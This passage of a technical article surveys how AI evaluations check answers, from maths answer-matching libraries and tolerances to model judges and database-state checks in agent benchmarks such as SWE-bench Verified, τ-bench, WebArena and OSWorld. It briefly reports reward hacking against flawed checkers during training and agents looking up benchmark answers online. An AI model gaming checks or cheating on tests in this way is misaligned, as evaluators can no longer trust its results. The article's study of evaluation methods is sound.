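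The studies agree more closely on a remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this on downloadable models by asking for a free-form answer and then for a reformatted version. Compared with asking for a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Fan put both stages in one prompt and recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. One of Nguyen and colleagues' templates asks for reasoning in ordinary text, a sentence starting "The final answer is", and then a JSON object with a single answer field. This adds few tokens and gives the checker a short, predictable piece of text to read.

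A builder can also give the model another chance to format its answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, includes a follow-up message for replies whose final answer is not in the required form. In response, the model should restate its answer in a box without reasoning about the problem again, or write "None" if it had not found one. This requires an extra request, but it separates models that can't solve the problem from those that solved it and left out the box.

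#### Small changes in wording

The wording of the request for an answer can affect accuracy, even when the format is simple. Ariel and colleagues told 29 models to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of replies still ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained reasoning. When the researchers tried four wordings of the request, accuracy rose with the share of long replies in every model where that share changed substantially.

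This matters most when a builder compares a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. For 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, changing the one sentence reversed which model gained more from reasoning. Builders should publish the exact prompt with their scores, and anyone comparing two models should check that both received the same prompt.

### Having others solve it blind

The person who wrote a question has trouble spotting its ambiguities because they already know what they meant. The last step is therefore to give the question to people who have not seen the answer.

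Mialon and colleagues gave each of 623 draft questions to two new annotators, who worked independently. The team accepted a question as written if both annotators reached the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. Overall, 68% of the questions met this standard, with 75% at the easiest level and 47% at the hardest. The team repaired the other questions where possible and removed the rest. Writing, checking and repairing a question took about two hours of annotators' time, or roughly 930 hours for the 466 questions in the benchmark.

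Someone has to judge whether a different answer comes from a mistake or from a reasonable reading of the question, and this is more difficult for hard questions. The low figure at the hardest level could reflect ambiguous wording, but it could also reflect annotators' mistakes, which are more likely when a question takes more steps to answer.

Agreement between three people also does not prove that a question has only one reading. GAIA's annotators all lived in the United States and might have shared assumptions about units or the order of day and month that a solver elsewhere would not make. They could also have relied on the same inaccurate web page and agreed on a wrong answer.

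The same exercise produced GAIA's human score of 92%, which is somewhat too high. Mialon and colleagues calculated it only from questions that passed validation, so it excludes every draft on which both annotators failed to reach the writer's answer.

Two annotators also independently solved each of the 240 questions in Yuan and colleagues' RuleTrek. In the first round, 86.3% of the questions had a unique answer and 76.7% passed all five quality checks, which also covered problems such as missing information and inconsistent files. After one round of revision, 95% passed, and the team continued until all did. The annotators worked with a verified map of the relevant rules, which agents attempting the full task do not receive. The map would have helped the annotators find errors, but it may also have steered them towards the writer's interpretation. GAIA's procedure is therefore the better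 model for testing whether the wording alone leads to one answer.

### What precise wording leaves out

Few users would write the astronaut question. Mialon and colleagues concede that some of GAIA's questions seem unnatural because they include the details needed to ensure a single answer. A real user would leave out many of these details, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one. They consider both kinds of reply hard to grade factually and leave them to future work.

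In the lake example, the original request tests whether an assistant notices that "biggest" has several meanings, chooses a sensible one and tells the user about it. It also tests whether the assistant knows that sources disagree about Saimaa. With the 46-word version, the assistant has none of these decisions to make and only has to read a table and add three numbers.

A narrow question can still be hard, because fixing the form of the answer need not make the answer easier to find. The astronaut question requires a semicolon in the answer, but the solver still has to recognise a person in a picture, find the right group and compare flight records. If users mostly need an assistant to find and combine information, a precise question can test that as well as a vague one.

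GAIA's early results give this argument some support. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.1% of the easiest questions without tools and 30.3% with tools that the researchers selected by hand. With those tools, it correctly answered 9.7% of the middle-level questions and none of the hardest. We would expect this pattern if the questions test the use of tools over many steps. The results do not show that the same systems would do well on requests that users worded themselves.

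Researchers could directly test whether narrow questions are a good substitute for real requests. They could collect real requests, write a precise version of each, and run a range of models on both. A program would mark the replies to the precise versions, and people who had not seen those marks would judge the replies to the originals. The narrow questions would be a good substitute if the models came out in nearly the same order on both versions, and if those that improved on one also improved on the other. The comparison would need models of similar ability, since almost any two tests will rank a very strong model above a very weak one.

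Researchers could also change only the formatting clauses, for example by asking for a box instead of a marked line. If scores changed much, that would suggest the test was partly measuring how well the assistant follows formatting instructions. Neither experiment would show how well an assistant handles ambiguity if the questions were precise enough to remove all of it. To test that, a builder would have to put some ambiguity back, perhaps by deleting the words "counting Saimaa as one lake", and check whether the assistant mentions the choice it made.

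## Extracting the final answer and comparing it with the reference

Models give correct answers in different forms no matter how carefully the prompt is written. A model may omit the box that the prompt asked for, or give a decimal where the reference is a fraction.

### Four steps

*Math-Verify* is a typical checker for short answers. This free library for marking mathematics comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It works in four steps.

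1. Find the final answer. The library searches the response with a series of patterns, from the most specific, such as a marked final answer, to the most general. If a pattern matches more than once, the library tries the last match first.
2. Identify the type. An answer may be a letter, a number, an algebraic expression, a set, an interval or a matrix. The builder can specify which types to look for, based on the reference answers. Hugging Face advises against looking for letters together with other types, because a stray "A" in a sentence could pass for a multiple-choice answer.
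3. Normalise and convert. The library removes boxes, extra spaces, layout commands and units, and repairs common slips such as a fraction written without its braces. It then converts the answer into an object in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If the conversion fails, it moves on to the next match.
4. Compare. The library first tests whether the two strings are identical. If they aren't, it can test whether two numbers agree to a set precision, whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, or whether two sets have the same members. A time limit stops calculations that run too long.

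### Six worked cases

Every rule that lets a correct answer through can also pass or fail the wrong thing when the question changes.

| Response | Reference | How the checker matches them | When the same rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | Evaluates both as numbers | The question asked for a fraction |
| 1,000 | 1000 | Removes the comma | The comma is a decimal point, as in much of Europe, or separates two entries |
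| 50% | 0.5 | Removes the sign and divides by 100 | The question asked "what percentage?" and the reference is 50 |
| x(x + 1) | x² + x | Simplifies the difference to zero | The question was to expand x(x + 1) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Compares them as sets | The order matters, as in a ranking |
| "12. No, 15." | 15 | Takes the last candidate | The response mentions another number after its answer |

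One third has no exact decimal form, so whether 0.333333 matches 1/3 depends on the precision used in the comparison. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which is built on Math-Verify, rounds to six decimal places by default, so it accepts 0.333333 but rejects 0.33.

Checkers follow different conventions for percentages. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave three checkers 20 answers with a percent sign. One accepted all 20 and the other two accepted none. The stored reference should therefore use the form that the prompt asks for.

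The algebraic case needs more than a direct comparison. In SymPy, the ordinary test for equality looks only at how an expression is written, so it treats x(x + 1) and x² + x as different. The SymPy developer Meurer (2012), in *Why doesn't Eq simplify?*, recommends subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the result:

(x² + x) − x(x + 1) = x² + x − x² − x = 0.

This works for most expressions in school and university mathematics. It can't work for all of them, because mathematicians have proved that no program can decide in every case whether two expressions are equal.

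Checking for equivalence can also be too lenient. If the task is to expand x(x + 1), a model that repeats the question has given an equivalent expression. Math-Verify guards against one version of this by rejecting the response 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), because a model asked to solve an inequality might have copied it from the question. It accepts the match when the inequality is the reference and the interval is the response. This safeguard is on by default, but builders can turn it off.

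HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, a similar library, has a setting for unordered lists that treats {1, 2} and {2, 1} as equal. Sets ignore repetition as well as order, so a checker that converts lists to sets will accept "1, 2, 2" when the reference is "1, 2". If repeated entries matter, as they do in a list of exam marks, the checker should sort both lists and compare them entry by entry.

When a response contains two candidate answers, checkers commonly take the last one, as Hazy Research, a Stanford research group, does in its checker for mathematics problems. This works when a response boxes 12, corrects a mistake and then boxes 15. But it wrongly fails a response that boxes the correct answer, 15, and then boxes 12 to show the result of a common mistake. It also passes a response that hedges with "12 or 15" if 15 is right. A stricter checker could reject any response that ends with two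 different answers, or leave the case to a person or a model judge.

### How large a difference to allow

Rounding and measurement make small differences between numbers unavoidable, so checkers often allow a tolerance. Let x be the response and y the reference. An absolute tolerance A allows the same difference whatever the size of the numbers:

|x − y| ≤ A.

A relative tolerance R allows a difference in proportion to the reference:

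|x − y| ≤ R|y|.

An absolute tolerance that suits one item may be useless for another. With a tolerance of A = 0.01, an answer of 250.01 passes when the reference is 250, which is probably fine. But an answer of 0.009 also passes when the reference is 0.002, even though it is more than four times the correct value.

A relative tolerance avoids this problem but can pass wrong whole numbers. Suppose the question asks how many ways there are to arrange some objects, the reference is 10,000, and R is 0.0001. The permitted difference is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so the checker passes 10,001, even though a count that is off by one is wrong.

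Xin found this fault in one of four checkers, a three-stage design that compares strings, then numbers, then algebra. Given 1,287 answers that were each off by exactly 1, it rejected all those with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all the rest. The overall false acceptance rate of 16% does not show this pattern. The fault would affect every item on a benchmark of large numbers and none on a benchmark of small ones.

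Relative tolerance also breaks down at zero. If the reference is 0, the permitted difference is 0, and a response of 0.000000000000001, perhaps left over from a computer's rounding, fails. The standard function for this in Python, a programming language, therefore combines the two kinds of tolerance:

|x − y| ≤ max(R × max(|x|, |y|), A).

The larger of the two allowances applies. By default, R is one billionth and A is zero, so a builder whose references include zero has to set A.

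The safest tolerance depends on the question. Counts and other whole numbers should match exactly. If the prompt asks for two decimal places, an absolute tolerance of 0.005 accepts an unrounded answer that would round to the reference. If a price changes while an agent is looking it up, the tolerance should be based on the size of that change.

### How often rules fail

Mistakes at any step can change a model's score. Until early 2025, Hugging Face ran its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, with a checker that required every mathematics answer to end with the same two sentences. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that this checker found no answer in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" and could not convert "100%" into a number. It read 0.333333 correctly but did not recognise it as 1/3. When Hugging Face re-marked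 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems with a new checker, Math-Verify, scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes that the old checker could not read.

Gupta and Joshi collect more recent error rates in their survey. These rates come from studies that tested different things, so they are not interchangeable.

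*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how rule-based checkers handle real model responses. It took problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the reference. Two people who marked 1,000 of the responses agreed closely with GPT-4o. The paper then tested three checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

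They report precision, the share of passed responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that pass. Recall is therefore one minus the false rejection rate. On every mathematics dataset, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, so almost all the responses they passed were correct, but their recall was lower.

| Checker | Recall in mathematics, average | Recall on Skywork-OR1, the worst of the four datasets | Recall in general science |
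|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL's checker mainly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. But even those two treated some equivalent answers as different, such as 45° and π/4, or the same formula written in full and in shorthand. The science questions came from a dataset that also covers subjects such as finance and has more varied answers. On that dataset, all three checkers rejected at least 40% of correct responses, though their precision was still 0.98 or higher.

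Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for answers from stronger models. They suggest that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. A rule-based checker may therefore underestimate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

High precision doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are correct, and a checker has a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99. On average, it passes about 84 correct responses and 0.85 wrong ones. Wrong responses make up only 1% of the passes, but only ten responses were wrong, so the false acceptance rate is over 8%.

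In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied only answers that a checker had rejected. They had a smaller DeepSeek model answer problems from a collection of over 250,000, with four attempts at each. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models reviewed these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with only one. They did not report a similar check of the remaining responses, so the true share could be higher.

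The 38.5% figure is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker rejects 100 of those along with all 200 wrong ones, a third of its rejections are mistakes, but its false rejection rate is only 12.5%. The figure is therefore compatible with the much lower false rejection rates that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

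Ordinary language in the response or the reference caused the most of these false rejections, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. A builder can prevent many of these rejections by asking for a number or a formula without words.

Xin did not use models' responses at all. Instead, Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificial, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection is then certain to be a mistake, and nobody has to judge it. Four checker configurations accepted very different shares of these rewrites:

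- Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions, accepted 53.8%.
- Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX, accepted 79.9%.
- The three-stage checker that passed 10,001 for 10,000 accepted 87.3%.
- A program from DeepSeek's mathematics work that tidies and compares strings accepted 95.2%.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. In the LaTeX setting, 93% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics. The three-stage checker never rejected a rewrite that it could process, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the rest. Fixing these problems would require better error handling for the three-stage checker and better text cleanup for Math-Verify.

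These percentages are weak evidence about which checker a builder should choose. Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, and Xin counted only the kinds that each configuration was meant to handle, so the four weren't tested on quite the same rewrites. The setup may also have put Math-Verify at a disadvantage. Hugging Face requires LaTeX to be enclosed in special markers, and Xin's printed examples have none. This might help explain why Math-Verify passed 93% of correct mathematics responses in Huang and colleagues' study but did so much worse here. Xin does establish that a library's name isn't enough to reproduce a score, so builders also need to publish its version and settings.

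### Asking a model to compare

A model judge can recognise equivalent answers that nobody wrote a rule for, without having to solve the problem itself. It is usually given the question as well as the two answers. For example, one of Huang and colleagues' model judges compared 45° with π/4, converted degrees to radians and accepted the answer.

Whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π in *AutoVerifier*. The first is wrong if the problem asks for an exact value, but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded one. A checker that compares only the two expressions can't distinguish these cases.

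Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But another model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

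Models also varied in accuracy when Huang and colleagues gave them only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected. These were hard cases, because the rules had already handled the easy ones. A general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified about half of the correct responses among them, but 16% of the responses it accepted were wrong. A smaller model trained specifically to compare answers identified 86% of the correct responses, and 10% of those it accepted were wrong.

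Persuasive text around a wrong answer may be part of the problem. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the reference is "Yes" and the response gives a long explanation before concluding "No". In another, a plausible account of how to look up a creator's name ends with the wrong person. Builders can reduce this risk by extracting the final answer and showing the judge only that part of the response. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Omni-R1* when they evaluate models on questions about images, using a fixed template for the comparison.

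### Combining rules and models

The simplest combination runs the rules first and has a model review only the responses they reject. Huang and colleagues paired Math-Verify with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Average recall on the four mathematics datasets rose from 0.93 to 0.96, while average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98. The small model did worse by itself. On one dataset, it passed only 78% of correct responses, compared with 95% for the rules, because it overcomplicated easy comparisons.

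If a model reviews only the answers that the rules reject, it can correct a wrongful rejection but can't catch a wrong answer that the rules accept, such as 10,001 in place of 10,000. Hazy Research uses the opposite order, in which a model compares the answer with the reference and rules apply only if that step fails. This design has most of the strengths and weaknesses of a model judge.

AutoVerifier's rules are small code modules, each of which returns "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict. The modules run in a fixed order, and the first verdict is final. If no module returns a verdict, GPT-5.4-Mini compares the answers.

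One module deals with missing units. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the question requires a torque in newton metres, the reference is "6.79Nm" and the response is "6.79". The module accepts the bare number because the question specifies the unit. It abstains if the response contains several final numbers or a unit it doesn't recognise. This is more careful than removing all units, which could make 10 centimetres equal to 10 metres.

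To build the modules, the researchers ran an early version of the checker on 5,000 examples with known verdicts and grouped its recurring mistakes. GPT-5.5 proposed a rule for each group, with examples of when it should and should not apply. The system kept a module only if it handled those examples correctly and caused no new errors on the full 5,000. Rules that needed judgement went into the model's prompt instead. The researchers then froze the whole system before testing it on four benchmarks for checkers.

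| Checker | Average accuracy over the four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact string match | 57.38 |
| Math-Verify | 65.80 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to compare answers | 89.37 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts | 91.03 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt | 91.29 |
| AutoVerifier's modules, then the same model and prompt | 93.05 |

These averages give each benchmark equal weight. The last two rows are the most informative, because they differ only in the modules. The modules added 1.76 points and removed 32.13% of the calls to the model. All 2,665 of their verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' labels, and 149 of them corrected a mistake the model would have made.

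AutoVerifier led its strongest rival on each benchmark by only 0.10 to 0.53 points. Differences this small may depend on the labels. When Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements, they attributed 53 to mislabelled or ambiguous cases and 27 to AutoVerifier. The four benchmarks include scientific and other varied answers, and one consists of especially hard cases, so the low scores for string matching and Math-Verify don't mean that such checkers fail a third or more of ordinary mathematics answers.

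### Choosing between them

Whether to add a model to a rule-based checker depends partly on how many responses are wrong. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones. Suppose also that having a model review the rejections cuts the false rejection rate to 4% but accepts 5% of the wrong responses.

If 80 of 100 responses are correct, the rules alone make eight mistakes. Combining them with the model reduces this to about four, of which three are false rejections and one is a false acceptance. If only 20 are correct, the rules alone make two mistakes, while the combination makes about five because there are 80 wrong responses it could wrongly accept. With these error rates, the combination makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 45% of the responses are correct. On a very hard benchmark, even a small false acceptance rate can account for much of the tested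 model's score.

Rules alone are the best choice when the builder can control the format and the answers are numbers, letters or simple formulas. Unlike a model judge, they don't change when a company updates its model. Huang and colleagues recommend rules where both precision and recall are high, and a combination of rules and a model judge where the rules miss too many correct answers. Rules miss too many on most benchmarks with units, varied notation or answers from several sciences. A model judge alone makes sense when the answers are phrases or sentences, because rules could grade few of them.

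Some judge models write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others are trained to give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues prefer the second kind. In their tests, irrelevant text in a response misled these judges much less often.

### Checkers as training rewards

When developers use a checker's verdicts as rewards in training, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. In one experiment they cite, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm. If some feature of a response makes the checker wrongly accept it, training reinforces that feature, and accuracy may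 stall or collapse even if the error was rare at first. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions under which rewards rise while correctness falls. They also show that what developers observe during training is not, in general, enough to reveal these errors, so developers need to check separately whether the rewarded responses are correct.

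## Checking code, proofs and changes to a system

A checker can run a program a model wrote, look up the records an agent changed, or verify a formal proof, instead of comparing text with a reference. These checks work regardless of wording or method, but only if the builder has specified the right condition to check. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found many tasks whose builders had not specified the right condition.

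### Running the code

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A model replies with this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The function returns whatever is in the middle of the list without sorting it first. Four unit tests, each with a chosen input and an expected output, give these results.

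| Input | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 7, 9, 12, 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

With only the first two tests, the checker passes a wrong program, because both lists are in order and have an odd length. Either of the other tests would catch the mistake.

Tests can also reject a correct program. The builder might add a test that expects 0 for an empty list, although the prompt doesn't mention empty lists and many programmers would raise an error instead. Or the tests might call a helper function named `sort_numbers`, which is in the builder's solution but which the model had no reason to write.

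HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems, averages 7.7 tests per problem, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds more tests. It uses a language model to generate new inputs and makes others by altering existing ones. HumanEval includes a working solution to each problem, so a program can run that solution to get the expected output for a new input.

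The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average, because the new tests caught wrong programs that the old ones had accepted. The EvalPlus researchers also made a version 47 times smaller that was about as effective, so most of the added tests caught the same mistakes.

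Adding tests reduces false acceptances, but a correct program that fails the old tests will still be rejected. New tests can also cause more false rejections if they include a generated input that the problem doesn't require programs to handle.

### SWE-bench Verified

False rejections caused much of the trouble with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether models can repair real software. Each problem is based on a fault that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The checker applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests, all of which must pass. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which guards against repairs that break something else.

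The tests come from the same code change as the human programmer's fix, so they may depend on details of that fix. To remove the worst cases, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed independently by three software engineers. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of the same ability, and developers adopted it as a standard test for new models.

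By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were holding it back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the problems seriously flawed:

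- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair that uses another name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered something that the description left out. A problem from the algebra library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the human programmer had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.
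- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Even if the other 418 were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, and a model that solved all 418 would score 83.6%, close to the best score already reached.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. The company had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix.

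The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the human fix also knows the names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this parameter at about that version. Over-specific tests therefore favour a model that remembers the fix over one that works out its own repair.

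OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same questioning found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI did not report a comparable audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests, so the case for it rests more on lower contamination than on better checking. Epoch AI's benchmark entry, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Even faultless tests would cover only how the code behaves, and a project's maintainers can still refuse to merge a fix that passes them all.

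Other benchmarks have had the same mismatch between instructions and tests. Terminal-Bench (2026), which gives agents tasks to complete from a command line, corrected 28 of its tasks in May 2026. The instructions for one task had specified a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests were written for the dialect of Spark, a different system. After the corrections, at least one agent could solve every task in the benchmark.

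### Checking a booking

For agents that change a database or a computer's files, a state check is the equivalent of running the code. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on 14 June and charge it to the card ending in 4421. Two direct flights, at 9:05 and 11:40, tie for cheapest at $189.

The builder's software first resets the reservations database to a saved copy. Without this step, an agent that did nothing could pass because of a booking left over from an earlier run. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, reports six such passes in its results, and removing them changed one of its conclusions. The software also needs to restore logins, since an agent that is signed out faces a different task.

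The agent might then sort the flights by price or read the whole list, and it might choose the wrong date and go back. None of this affects the verdict, because the checking program tests only the result. When the agent stops, the program queries the database for every booking added, changed or deleted since the reset, and compares these changes with the acceptable ones.

| Changes in the database | Verdict |
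|---|---|
| A booking on the 9:05, charged to card 4421 | Pass |
| A booking on the 11:40, charged to card 4421 | Pass |
| Bookings on both flights | Fail, because the customer asked for one |
| A booking on the 9:05, charged to another card | Fail, if the checker reads the payment record |
| None, though the agent reports a booking | Fail |

If the builder solves the task once and stores the result, the reference will contain only one of the two flights, and the checker will fail every agent that picks the other. The builder can list both, or add a condition to the prompt, such as "the earlier one if prices are equal". Listing both keeps the request natural, but listing becomes impractical when a task has dozens of acceptable results. The checker can instead test that there is one new booking, for a direct flight on the right date at the lowest price, charged to the right card.

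### Side effects

A checker that queries only part of the database will miss damage elsewhere. If it checks only that the customer has a seat on the 9:05 flight, it will pass an agent that also cancelled the customer's return flight. τ-bench would catch this because it compares whole databases, but in a larger system, comparing everything would fail correct runs because of harmless differences, such as the time of the last login. The benchmark's builder can instead list the fields that are allowed to change and require the rest to stay the same.

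Some side effects leave no trace in the final state. An agent might cancel a booking by mistake and then make it again, or send the customer's details to the wrong address. Catching these errors requires inspecting the log of the agent's actions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from four of them. They found agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card, and others looking up the benchmark's answers online. They also found from the logs that one ready-made agent for τ-bench had access to data it should not have had, so they discarded its results.

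### When the right act is to change nothing

When a request is impossible or against the rules, the correct final state is the unchanged one, so even an agent that crashes immediately passes a check of that state. Empty responses passed many of τ-bench's airline items this way. The checker also needs some evidence that the agent identified why it should not act.

*WebArena Verified*, an audited version of the WebArena benchmark, requires this evidence directly. In the original, agents answered "N/A" to any task they considered impossible. In the new version, they must give a status code instead, and ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* lists separate codes for cases such as a nonexistent item, an action the agent lacks permission for and data the site rejects. An agent could still guess the code, but it can no longer pass by giving the same answer to every impossible task.

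Benchmark builders can also be wrong about what is impossible. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, the agent should declare about 8% of the tasks infeasible. One task was to set a custom background in a code editor that has no such setting. Agents did it by installing an extension, and the checker failed them because they hadn't declared the task infeasible.

### What the audits found

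The method is sound, but builders often get the reference state wrong. On the leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues, the entry *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some stored references have the wrong passenger details. Others include a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Some tasks involve dates that have already passed. The cleaned set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only the remaining 26 tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected tasks in the benchmark, drawing largely on outside audits such as one from Amazon.

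WebArena's weaknesses are mostly in how it checks answers. Many of its 812 tasks are requests for information, and the original checker often looked for a particular string in the reply. WebArena Verified reviewed every task and reference answer. Its checker takes replies in JSON and compares values by type, so "Jan" matches "January". For tasks that change something, it verifies the change on the server. This reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one agent tested.

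The new checker also requires the agent to report any data the task asks for, whereas the original could pass an agent that only opened the right page. It works from recorded traffic between the browser and the site, so researchers can re-mark old runs without rebuilding the websites. The "Hard" subset has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in ServiceNow's documentation, so anyone quoting results on it should give the version.

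In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much the checker's mistakes matter. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and reviewed every run that the checker had marked as failed. Each run had a memory aid that tracked progress, and some also had written guidance on how to do the task. The table shows the number of tasks passed.

| Setup | Checker's verdict | After human review |
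|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, up to 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| Memory aid and guidance, up to 15 actions | 49 | 61 |
| Memory aid, up to 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| Memory aid and guidance, up to 25 actions | 51 | 63 |

The review raised scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. It also shrank an unexpected gap between two setups. By the checker's count, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks when allowed ten more actions. After the review, the difference was one task. The checker's mistakes varied between setups, so its scores were unreliable even for ranking them.

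Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrected scores still include any wrong results that the checker had passed. WebArena's checker also passes some wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a question about a journey on foot and by car whose reference answer is 63 minutes. The checker accepted "45 minutes" for the walk and "8 minutes" for the drive, which add up to 53.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged each run, and people reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the rest. The researchers found that 10.7% of the runs had succeeded and another 4.7% involved a broken task. In one broken OSWorld task, the agent was asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

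| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena, which tests office tasks in business software, checks specific records and fields in the software's database. Its checker showed no errors in 24 runs. This fits the idea that checking the right parts of a system's state is more reliable than matching text, but 24 runs are too few to establish it. A checker that wrongly failed one in ten of these runs would still have about an 8% chance of showing no errors in the sample. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where search engines blocked them with CAPTCHAs.

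These are shares of failed runs, so their effect on a score depends on how often an agent fails. If an agent is marked as failing 60% of tasks and 10.7% of those failures are really successes, its score is about 6 points too low. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared automatic verdicts on web agents with experts' judgements, also found that rule-based checks tend to undercount successes.

### Repairing OSWorld

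OSWorld's history shows how much work a set of state checks can take. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checking before releasing the benchmark's 369 tasks in April 2024. Over the next fifteen months, users reported about 300 further problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that about ten people spent two months on the repairs.

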